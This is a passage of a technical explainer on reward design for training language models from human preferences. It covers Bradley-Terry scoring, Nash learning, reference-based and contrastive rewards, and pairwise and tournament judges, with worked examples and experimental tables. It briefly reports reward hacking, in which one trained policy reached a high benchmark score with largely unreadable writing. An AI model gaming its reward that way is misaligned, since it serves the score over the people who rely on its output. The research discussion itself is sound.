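Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, to show that judges differ in how much they notice. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference varied by a factor of six between people. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times indicated the size of the difference in a way that single choices did not. Judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging a long answer, and the experiment does not show how much attention varies in preference data for language models.

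### Nash learning from human feedback

Instead of training a policy to maximise a score, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats training as a game between two policies, π and π′. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. The aim is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π⋆ = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

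Because the two payoffs always add up to 1 and the players have the same options, a policy exists that wins at least half the time against every opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so their pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

In the three-group example with equal groups, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. A policy that always produced response 1 would lose two times in three to one that always produced response 2. Every response wins half the time against the even mixture.

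A small change in group sizes moves the equilibrium only slightly, but it can completely change the output of a policy that maximises the fitted score without a KL penalty. Suppose the first group makes up 32% of the population and the other two 34% each. The equilibrium produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. If the groups change to 34%, 33% and 33%, these probabilities become 33%, 33% and 34%. The score-maximising policy always produces response 1 in the first population and response 2 in the second. A KL penalty would make this change smaller. In the first population, the top score exceeds the bottom one by only about 0.03, so with β = 1 and equal initial probabilities the policy would still produce each response about a third of the time.

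The method also has a KL penalty, which it subtracts from each player's payoff. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, and Nash-MD is an algorithm for finding it. If πₜ is the current policy and η the step size, each step has two parts:

mix(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ)

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats mix))

The first line moves the current policy slightly towards the initial policy, giving a mixture of the two. The second raises the probability of each response according to how often it beats a response drawn from that mixture.

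Suppose the initial policy produces the three responses equally often, the current policy produces them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, η = 1 and β = 0.1. The mixture is 57%, 21% and 21%. Against responses drawn from this mixture, response 1 wins 50% of the time, response 2 wins 56% and response 3 wins 44%. After the update, the probabilities are 57%, 23% and 20%. Response 2 gains the most because it beats the response the policy overuses.

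Ordinary self-play can keep circling the equilibrium, so that only the average of the past policies converges. With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges, so developers don't have to store a series of large models. If the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately and the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

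For language models, the researchers use an approximation based on the policy gradient. The current policy generates y, and a mixture of the current and initial policies generates an opponent y′ token by token. The weight on y in the update is

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

The algorithm therefore still receives one number for each response, but the number depends on which opponent the response happened to meet.

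They tested this on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. The opponent was a mixture of the current and initial policies, set by a coefficient m that ranged from 0 (the current policy alone) to 1 (the initial policy alone). They trained each policy for 10,000 steps, then used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. They also trained an RLHF policy on a Bradley-Terry reward model as a baseline.

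| Mixing coefficient m | Wins against the initial policy (%) | Wins against the RLHF policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| 1 (initial policy only) | 94.3 | 14.8 |

The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. A light mixture worked best, and training against the initial policy alone worked worst. The comparison with RLHF does not isolate the effect of dropping the scalar reward, because the two methods used different learned models of the judges and different KL coefficients. The researchers state that they did not set out to show that one method is superior. The results also do not confirm the convergence theorem. With the coefficient they used, β = 0.008, the bound after 10,000 steps would be 12.5, which is too loose to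 show that a policy is near equilibrium.

### How far real comparisons depart from a score

If real preferences nearly satisfy the cycle condition, a scalar reward loses little and is much easier to use. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a pairwise preference model. In the summarisation project, the pairwise preference model's accuracy on held-out human choices peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

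Xing looked for cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, the dataset had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores could explain and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In simulated votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, sampling noise alone produced a cyclic remainder of 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations.

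The votes therefore probably do not come from a single set of scores, but a single set fits them very closely. The best-fitting set lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. (A fair coin toss carries one bit.) The evidence for a cyclic part also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

These votes compare whole models and are pooled over many prompts and people, so they do not show how often cycles occur among responses to one prompt. Pooling could create a cyclic part that is absent from any one person's choices, or hide cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts.

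The win rates that PaLM 2 assigned in the summarisation experiment show a similar pattern for an AI judge. The policy with m = 0.125 beat every other policy. It beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, and the RLHF policy beat the m = 1 policy 85.2% of the time. If each policy had a single score, the m = 0.125 policy would beat the m = 1 policy 90% of the time, but it did so only 83.7% of the time. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 0.51, about five times the standard error if the samples were independent. Three other policies formed a cycle of majorities, but each majority was so narrow that chance could explain it.

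So in both datasets a single score mostly ranks the models correctly by strength but gets the size of the gaps somewhat wrong. This supports using scalar rewards to rank models more strongly than it supports using them in training, where a slight error in the scores can cause a large change in the policy's responses if the KL penalty is small.

### What each approach loses

The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. That may suit a general-purpose assistant, but it can favour bland answers. Bradley-Terry training applies this rule, though no one chose it. If developers first replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's choice, they get a different rule, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats.

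If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred response higher, but a real reward model may not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a proof that a reward model with fixed text features and a linear final layer can reverse the order. This can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and a better fit on many other pairs can outweigh a worse fit on the unanimous one.

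The survey also compares how well the two approaches serve people on average when people disagree. Suppose each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with score gaps equal to k times the difference in satisfaction. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. For large k and no KL penalty, distortion is at least about k for Bradley-Terry training and at most about k/2 for Nash learning. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee less than about k/2. These worst-case bounds do not predict the difference on ordinary prompts.

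Nash learning also does better on Xing's example. The fitted scores favour G, but F beats both G and H by majority vote, so the equilibrium without a KL penalty always produces F. If a default tendency had turned the majority against F, Nash learning would have favoured the wrong response too.

But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nash learning can make a response less likely when it becomes more popular. Suppose 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each with probability 0.6. The equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. If some people then move response 1 above response 3, so that 1 beats 3 with probability 0.7, the equilibrium changes to 25% for response 1, 50% for response 2 and 25% for response 3. Response 2 benefits because response 3, the only response that beats it, has become less popular. The Borda count cannot produce this reversal.

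Kim and colleagues also criticise both methods for ignoring minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other, both methods always produce the first when there is no KL penalty. If support for the first fell by two percentage points, both would always produce the second. The Nash equilibrium therefore changes abruptly with two responses, although it changed smoothly in the three-group example. With a scalar reward and equal initial probabilities, a KL penalty with β = 1 makes the policy match the judges' ratio, as it did for A and B, but with β = 0.01 the policy still produces the first response 98% of the time.

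Their alternative is to give each response a probability that reflects the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons cannot determine that share exactly, because populations with different first choices can produce the same pairwise probabilities. The researchers work out which shares are compatible with the data and choose a policy that gives every group some representation. This makes sense for questions of taste, but few people would want a policy to repeat a medical error 49% of the time because 49% of judges missed it.

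## Scoring a response against a fixed reference

A developer can compare a response with one chosen response to the same prompt, called the reference response, and base the reward on how clearly the first response wins. The reference provides the zero point that pairwise comparisons do not determine. This method does not require assuming that a single score explains every choice the judges make.

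### Two rewards from one comparison

Write y_ref for the reference response. The centred score of a response y is

r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

The prompt's offset C(x) cancels in this difference. Responses A, B and C have centred scores of 2, 0 and −1 if B is the reference, and 3, 1 and 0 if C is the reference.

The win probability is the probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is the sigmoid of the centred score, so against B the three responses get 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. A pairwise preference model can output the win probability directly, without scores. In the earlier example, no three scores could fit the judges' choices, but the judges preferred A to C with probability 0.6, so A's win probability against C is 0.6.

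Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a "good" response as one that a judge would prefer to the reference. A poor answer can therefore count as good if the reference is worse. Rewards for different prompts are also hard to compare, because each is relative to its own reference. If tax answer A scores 2 points above its reference and poem D scores 1 point above its own, judges would choose A over its reference more reliably than D over its own, but A may not be the better response. The reference also sets only the zero of the scale, so an obvious typo can still lower the reward more than a legal mistake.

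### The early convention of one offset for all prompts

Early projects dealt with the missing zero by subtracting a single constant. Christiano and colleagues scaled their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, since the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem". *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a similar step every 100,000 actions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 found by trial and error. One constant suited these tasks because people compared clips that began from different points in the same game, which linked rewards across the whole game and left only one offset undetermined.

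Language models have many prompts, and judges compare responses within each one. The convention nevertheless carried over:

| Project | What averages zero |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Responses from the initial policy, over all prompts (with variance 1) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human-written summaries in the dataset |
| InstructGPT | Answers that contractors wrote as demonstrations |

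Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward to keep its scale steady, because in some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* normalizes the reward because shifting it does not change the reward model's loss. These papers average the reward over prompts as well as responses, although Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier work set the average to zero "for all x", which sounds like a separate offset for each prompt.

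In the last two projects, the reward is r(x,y) − m, where m is the average raw score of the human-written responses across the dataset. If we add C(x) to the raw scores, the reward changes by C(x) minus the average of C over all prompts. Subtracting m therefore removes a constant shared by all prompts, but not the differences in C between prompts.

Suppose the dataset has two prompts. The human-written tax answer scores 1 and the human-written poem scores 7, so their mean, m, is 4. Subtracting m gives response A, with a raw score of 2, a reward of −2, and poem D, with a raw score of 5, a reward of 1. But A beats the human tax answer with probability 0.73, while D beats the human poem with probability only 0.12. Subtracting each prompt's own human score instead gives centred scores of 1 for A and −2 for D, so the single offset gave both rewards the wrong sign.

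When Stiennon and colleagues evaluated their policies, they measured how often people preferred a policy's summary to the human-written summary of the same post. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after training on human feedback, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The human summaries served as references for each prompt in the evaluation, but the training reward used only their average score.

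### What zero means under each reference

A human-written answer seems the natural choice of reference. A reward of zero then means that a response is as good as that answer, so the standard depends on the writer. In the Reddit project, labelers gave the top rating, 7, to 23% of the human-written summaries and 45% of those from the largest trained policy. For a dataset of news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary.

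A reference sampled from the initial policy is easy to obtain, and a score of zero then means "no better than before reinforcement learning". But one sample may be unusually good or bad. If the initial policy produces A, B and C equally often, B's centred score is −2, 0 or 1, depending on whether the reference is A, B or C. Averaging B's win probability over many samples gives 0.45, the probability that B beats a random response from the initial policy.

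Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references for harmlessness. Zero then means "as harmless as a refusal", a sensible threshold when someone asks for dangerous instructions. They judged such responses unsuitable as references for helpfulness. For example, if a refusal to answer the tax question has a raw score of −6, then A, B and C beat it with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.998 and 0.993, so all three rewards are nearly 1 even though A is much better than C.

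For helpfulness they used a high percentile instead. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the initial policy, scored them, and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score on a prompt and one for the standard deviation. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution of scores, they estimated the 85th percentile and used it as the reference score. A response with a reward of zero is therefore estimated to be better than 85% of what the initial policy would have written. The estimate cancels C(x) only to the extent that the predictors have learned it. A pairwise preference model compares two texts, so it cannot use a percentile score as its reference and would need an actual response near that percentile.

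| Reference | Centred score of 0, or win probability of ½ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | As good as this writer's answer | Costly, and quality varies |
| One sample from the initial policy | As good as one draw from the initial policy | Noisy |
| Canned refusal | No better than refusing | Too easy to beat on ordinary prompts |
| 85th percentile of sampled scores | Better than 85% of the initial policy's responses | Needs many samples and individual scores |

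Wang, Nagpal and colleagues advise choosing a reference level that is good, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. The difficulty of the reference matters most when the reward is a win probability, because the sigmoid is steepest where the two responses are evenly matched. A small improvement in the score raises the win probability about a hundred times as much at a centred score of 0 as at 6. For similar reasons, the InstructGPT researchers evaluated all their models against one whose performance was near the middle of the range.

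The reference score also has to vary with the prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set it to 0 for every prompt while keeping their usual reward, the logarithm of the win probability, and the policy did worse than one trained on raw scores. They point out that a fixed threshold has no clear meaning when the scores for each prompt have their own arbitrary offset.

### Contrastive rewards

An early test of rewards with a reference for each prompt came from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled k responses to each training prompt from the initial policy and scored them with the reward model. During training they subtracted the mean of those scores:

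contrastive reward = r(x,y) − [r(x,y₁) + … + r(x,y_k)]/k

The samples are ready before training starts, so the method adds no generation to the training loop. A larger k makes the zero point less noisy. In the example with A, B and C, averaging five samples instead of using one reduces the standard deviation of the reference score from 1.25 to 0.56.

They argue that the subtraction also protects training from an unreliable reward model. Suppose the reward is always 0 or 1, and the reward model gives a bad response 1 with probability c₀ and a good response 0 with probability c₁. A response that is good with probability q then has an average reward of c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)q. If the reference is good with probability q_ref, subtracting its average reward leaves

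(1 − c₀ − c₁)(q − q_ref)

The rate of false positives, c₀, cancels, and the remaining factor shrinks the reward on prompts where the reward model makes many mistakes. The same factor shrinks the difference between any two responses to the prompt even without a reference, so the only effect due to the reference is the removal of c₀, which is another constant for each prompt.

The experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and compared the method with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The contrastive policy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness prompts and 6.1 points on a separate safety dataset. For helpfulness, the paper gives two different margins, 23.0 and 18.5 points. In tests with Mistral 7B, the method cut the success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous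 answers from 11.6% to 4.3%, but the model's score on a general conversation benchmark barely changed, from 6.88 to 6.90.

More reference samples seemed to help. On helpfulness, the margin over PPO was 2.9 points with one sample, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. With about 100 prompts per comparison, each margin has a standard error of roughly 9 points, so the trend is only suggestive. The paper reports a similar trend for summaries, but its printed win and loss rates imply that the method lost with one and three samples. The size of the gain also varied with the automatic evaluator. On the dataset that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, one outside reward model scored the contrastive policy above PPO on 54.4% of prompts and another did so on 77.2%, though both were trained on the same preference data.

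These results do not isolate the effect of moving the zero, because Shen and colleagues changed the scale too. They dropped a standard step that divides rewards by their running standard deviation, then multiplied the contrastive reward by

λ = running mean of raw scores / running mean of contrastive rewards

This makes the reward depend on the arbitrary offset again. If the raw scores average 3 and the contrastive rewards average 1, then λ = 3. Adding 10 to every raw score leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but raises λ to 13. Subtracting 5 instead lowers λ to −2, and training would then favour the worse responses. The gains suggest that λ did not turn negative in these runs, but the strength of the reward still depended on an offset that the comparisons do not determine.

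Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centring rewards without changing their scale made no difference to performance on helpfulness. This fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels. The gain from contrastive rewards therefore probably comes at least partly from the change of scale, along with any reduction in the noise of the updates.

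Shen and colleagues also found that their method tended to help most on prompts where the initial policy's responses had low raw scores. They interpret these as the harder prompts, but raw scores include C(x), so a low average may instead reflect the prompt's offset. The data selection experiments described earlier suggest that the offsets carry some information about quality, so this interpretation could be partly right.

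### Pairwise-RL and its anchor

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) use the win probability itself as the reward. In their system, Pairwise-RL, they ask a language model whether one response to a prompt is better than another and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They trained this model on 261,760 human comparisons.

Such models often favour whichever response comes first. Xu and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and added a small penalty for inconsistent answers. When they compute the reward, they ask the question in both orders and average:

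reward of y = ½ [P("yes", y is better than y_ref) + P("no", y_ref is not better than y)]

Suppose y and y_ref are identical, and the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time only because of a bias toward the first position. Then y scores 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders keeps the midpoint at 0.5 even if the model still has some positional bias.

Xu and colleagues call the reference the "ground truth", but no person wrote it. They considered human annotation too hard to scale, so they sampled n responses from the initial policy and kept the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. In experiments on a smaller model, they varied how they chose the reference:

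| Reference | Overall result after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Stronger references helped up to the best of 30. Xu and colleagues suspect that beyond that point, the highest scores increasingly reflect the reward model's errors. Surprisingly, the worst of five beat a single sample. They attribute this to consistency, and a calculation supports the idea. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, the reference's percentile has a standard deviation of 29 points for a single sample, 14 for the worst of five, and 3 for the best of 30. So although the worst of five is a weak reference, it is more consistent across prompts than a single sample. Still, results differed by only 2.5 points across all the references, and individual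 skills did not all follow the same pattern. Coding results were best with a single sample.

In the main comparison, on a model with 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 on an internal evaluation and ordinary PPO scored 50.9. On eight public benchmarks, its average was about one point higher. It gained 4.0 points on KORBench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Xu and colleagues credit much of the improvement to less reward hacking. But Pairwise-RL changed both the reward and the preference model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The pairwise preference model was already more accurate, at 69.5% against 65.8% on internal data.

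PPO's critic has to predict the reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far, but the reward also depends on the reference. B's win probability is 0.12 if the reference is A and 0.73 if it is C, so a critic that is not given the reference has to estimate how strong it is. Xu and colleagues tried two solutions.

They first showed the reference to the critic. This gave the critic the same information as the preference model, but the policy didn't have the reference, and they worried that this mismatch would push the policy in the wrong direction. The worry seems overstated in principle. The reference exists before the policy writes its response, so a prediction that uses it is still a valid baseline. A poorly trained critic could still do harm, because PPO also uses the critic's predictions partway through a response.

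In the other version they hid the reference and trained the critic on scores for single responses, which they obtained by fitting a scoring function s to the win probabilities. This critic did worse on five of six skills, including 34.0 against 36.4 on mathematics and 15.8 against 18.9 on coding. Xu and colleagues blame the information lost in fitting single scores to comparisons. The formula they print has another problem, which is a misplaced zero. It minimises

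[P(y beats y_ref) − (s(x,y) − s(x,y_ref))]²

When two responses are identical, the win probability is 0.5, but the difference between their scores is always 0. Subtracting 0.5 from the win probability, or taking its log-odds, would remove the mismatch. If the code follows the formula, the experiment may exaggerate how much hiding the reference hurts.

### Average score and average win probability

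Under the Bradley-Terry model, the centred score and the win probability always rank individual responses to the same prompt in the same order, because the sigmoid is always increasing. They can rank policies differently, because a policy's responses vary.

Suppose a reference response scores 0. An uneven policy produces a response that scores 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while a steady policy always produces a response that scores 2. The uneven policy has the higher average score, 4.5, but it beats the reference with probability ½σ(10) + ½σ(−1) = 0.63, compared with σ(2) = 0.88 for the steady policy.

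The averages differ because the sigmoid flattens out at high scores. Raising a response's score from 2 to 10 adds 8 points but increases its win probability by only 0.12. A score of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the response, but the comparisons don't show that this is worth five times as much as a score of 2. Using the win probability gives such high scores less weight, but it treats a narrow loss on an important prompt the same as a narrow loss on a trivial one.

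*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the disagreement decides which policy is best. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 = 2.20 and log 2 = 0.69, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the policy is free to choose, it should always produce the second response, which is best by either measure. But suppose it must produce the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average score it can then reach is 0.73, by producing the first two responses in that ratio and never the third. Always producing the third scores only 0.69, yet it beats the mixture with probability

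⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × 2/11 = 50/99

which is just over one half. The constraint looks artificial, but the paper notes that a KL penalty can impose something close to it by making some mixtures of responses much cheaper than others. Without any constraint or penalty, a policy can pick the best response to each prompt, and the two objectives agree.

### When the reference decides the ranking

The win probability has a further complication, since the preferred policy can depend on the reference. If the reference scores 8 instead of 0, the ranking of the two policies reverses:

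| Policy | Average raw score | Wins against a reference scoring 0 | Wins against a reference scoring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 4.5 | 63% | 44% |
| Steady | 2 | 88% | 0.2% |

The steady policy, which rarely fails, does better than the uneven policy against a weak reference, but the uneven policy, which sometimes excels, does better against a strong one. In a direct contest, the uneven policy wins 52% of the time, so even the steady policy's large lead against the weaker reference does not predict which policy judges would prefer. Changing the reference does not affect the gap between the policies' average centred scores, because it shifts both averages by the same amount.

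When preferences form a cycle, the reference can also reverse the ranking of single responses. In the earlier example with three equal groups of people, the win probabilities are:

| Reference | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Response 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Response 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1, 3, 2 |

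Each response ranks first under one reference and last under another. With response 1 as the fixed reference and no KL penalty, the best policy always produces response 2, even though judges would prefer response 3 over response 2 two-thirds of the time.

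## Reference responses drawn from the model in training

The references in the previous section stayed fixed while the policy improved, so even a good one can eventually become as easy to beat as a canned refusal. Policy responses that score 6 and 7 points above the reference beat it with probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9991. If the judge only names a winner, all 16 responses in a group of such responses will beat the reference about 97% of the time, and there is then no way to tell from the verdicts which responses are better.

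If the judge reports exact probabilities, GRPO can magnify the tiny gap between them by dividing by the standard deviation. But real judges make errors much larger than 0.0016, and the division magnifies those errors too.

A reference written by the current policy improves along with the responses compared against it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, first considered reusing a good response from one round of training as the reference for the next, but rejected this because such a reference soon became too weak. They give no figures for how quickly it weakened.

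### Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization

Their method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), trains a model for creative writing. The judge is a language model with 32 billion parameters that reads two responses, writes a critique and gives each a score from 0 to 10. BRPO uses only which score is higher. For each prompt:

1. The policy generates a group of responses, for example 16.
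2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the responses in the group with the reference.
4. A response gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't.
5. If the verdicts add up to more than 0.6 times the group size in either direction, the algorithm drops the prompt from the batch.
6. Otherwise each verdict serves directly as the advantage, so the update makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

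BRPO doesn't subtract the group mean, because the average reward over random references is already fixed. One of any two responses must win, so

P(i beats j) + P(j beats i) = 1

A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes 1 to the sum of all the win probabilities. That sum has G(G − 1) terms, so their average is

[G(G − 1)/2] / [G(G − 1)] = 1/2

With verdicts of +1 and −1, the average is 0. The derivation doesn't assume that a single score explains the preferences, so it holds even when they form a cycle.

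The printed rule differs slightly from this. A response that ties gets −1, and so does the reference, because it cannot beat itself. So even without ties, the average reward in a group of 16 is −1/16. In a variant with two votes, a response must win both to get +1. If two responses are evenly matched and each vote is an independent coin toss, that happens a quarter of the time, so the average reward is −0.5.

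### How the draw decides who is rewarded

We extend the running example with a fourth response, K, which has a raw score of 1, and assume the judge always picks the response with the higher score.

| Reference | A (score 2) | K (score 1) | B (score 0) | C (score −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reference | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| K | +1 | reference | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | reference | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | reference |
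| Average | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

The update makes K less likely if the reference is A and more likely if it is B or C. The averages rank the responses correctly, but each update uses only one row of the table. K's verdict has a standard deviation of 0.94 around an average of 0.33, so the policy needs many groups to learn that responses like K are slightly better than average.

The filter in step 5 removes the most lopsided draws. When A is the reference, for example, the printed rule gives all four responses −1, including the best one, and the filter drops the group. But the filter can also discard much of the text the policy generates, and it discards more when the judge is more consistent. With 16 responses and a perfectly consistent judge, a group survives only if its reference ranks between 5th and 13th, so the filter drops 7 groups in 16. If the judge decided by coin toss, it would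 drop only about 2%.

### The writing experiments

Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO on a scalar reward model. They started with two models, a base model with no supervised fine-tuning and an in-house model that already had some. They evaluated the trained models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 of their own prompts, scored by a separate reward model they had trained on human judgements.

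| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Scalar reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The scalar reward did better on WritingBench, and BRPO did better on the researchers' own test. The researchers attribute the score of 8.87 to reward hacking, because that model's responses had become largely unreadable. The base model's responses were about 31% shorter when it was trained with BRPO than with the scalar reward, and they contained 86% less text explaining how well they met the request.

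People also compared the fine-tuned models on 166 prompts. They preferred the BRPO model to its starting point 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. They preferred the BRPO model to the scalar-trained model 28 times and the scalar-trained model 18 times, with 120 ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

On a creative writing test, the pairwise judge agreed with the preference labels 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model, which had about twenty times as much training data. Higher accuracy on such tests therefore doesn't explain the gains. They might come from the moving reference, but BRPO also replaced unrestricted scores with +1 and −1, and the experiments don't separate the two changes.

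### More opponents, more judge calls

Comparing each response with more opponents makes its reward less noisy. For an average response, the win rate against k random opponents has a standard error of about 0.5/√k, which is 0.5 for one opponent and 0.18 for eight. The cost for a group of 16 depends on how the developer chooses the opponents:

| Method | Comparisons | Opponents per response |
|---|---|---|
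| All pairs | 120 | 15 |
| Responses in a circle, each against its neighbours | 16 | 2 |
| One random member as reference | 15 | 1 |
| One extra, greedily decoded reference | 16 | 1 |
| Eight fixed references | 128 | 8 |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 30 | 2 to 5 for most |

Judging every pair in both orders, to offset position bias, doubles these numbers.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it gives one reference per policy and removes the randomness of sampling one. But a consistent judge then only splits the group into responses better and worse than that reference. If the greedy response is as good as B, A and K both win, and their verdicts don't show which is better. The average reward also needn't be one half, because the greedy response isn't a random sample.

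Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, counted wins instead. Their judge is a language model that reasons in writing before it names a winner, which makes its stated probabilities less useful because they tend to collapse towards certainty. In one version, a response's reward is proportional to the number of group members it beats. If the verdicts form a cycle, the algorithm overrides those with the least support among repeated votes. In the other version, the reward counts wins against eight references, or anchors, from a fixed policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with groups of eight responses and measured how often it beat GPT-4 on two sets of prompts:

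| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Probability of beating a greedy response | 8 | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Wins within the group | up to 28 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | up to 224 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 41.3 | 11.2 |

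Counting wins helped, but it also used more judging. The paper's headline gain, from 35.8% to 41.3%, came with an increase from 8 judge calls to 512. The paper presents anchors as the method that needs less judging for large groups, but this is true only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as responses. With eight of each, using anchors takes more judge calls than comparing every pair.

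Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue against drawing references from the current policy. As the policy improves, its references get stronger, so the reward for an unchanged response falls and the training target keeps moving. That is true, but the group mean in GRPO has the same effect with an ordinary reward model. A stronger reference also doesn't change how the responses rank, unless the judge's preferences can't be captured by giving each response a single score. In the experiments, group comparisons and fixed anchors performed about equally well on AlpacaEval 2, where each result has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The anchors apparently stayed useful as the policy improved, though the training set had only 7,500 prompts.

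Tournaments make ranking long responses less work. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that plan trips and write research reports using outside tools. When a judge scored each attempt on its own, scores for good attempts clustered between 0.8 and 0.9, and repeated scores for one attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. GRPO then amplified the noise by dividing by that small spread.

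Zhang and colleagues seed their tournament by having the judge first compare every attempt with a greedily decoded one. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the winner advances, and an attempt's rank depends on the round it reaches. Without seeding, two strong attempts could meet early and the loser would rank too low. Zhang and colleagues report that seeded tournaments estimate advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs.

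*ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of tournament and converts the ranks, which run from 0 for the best attempt to N − 1 for the worst, into rewards:

reward = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

Four attempts get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the judge is consistent, each reward equals the attempt's average win rate against a random reference, which the last row of the earlier table gives on a scale from −1 to +1. Counting wins within the group gives the same advantages after GRPO normalises them. BRPO compares each attempt with only one opponent, so its result is a noisy estimate of the reward that a full ranking would give.

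Ranks cannot bunch together. The drawback is that if all four attempts are equally good, the tournament still assigns 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and chance decides which attempt gets which value.

### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

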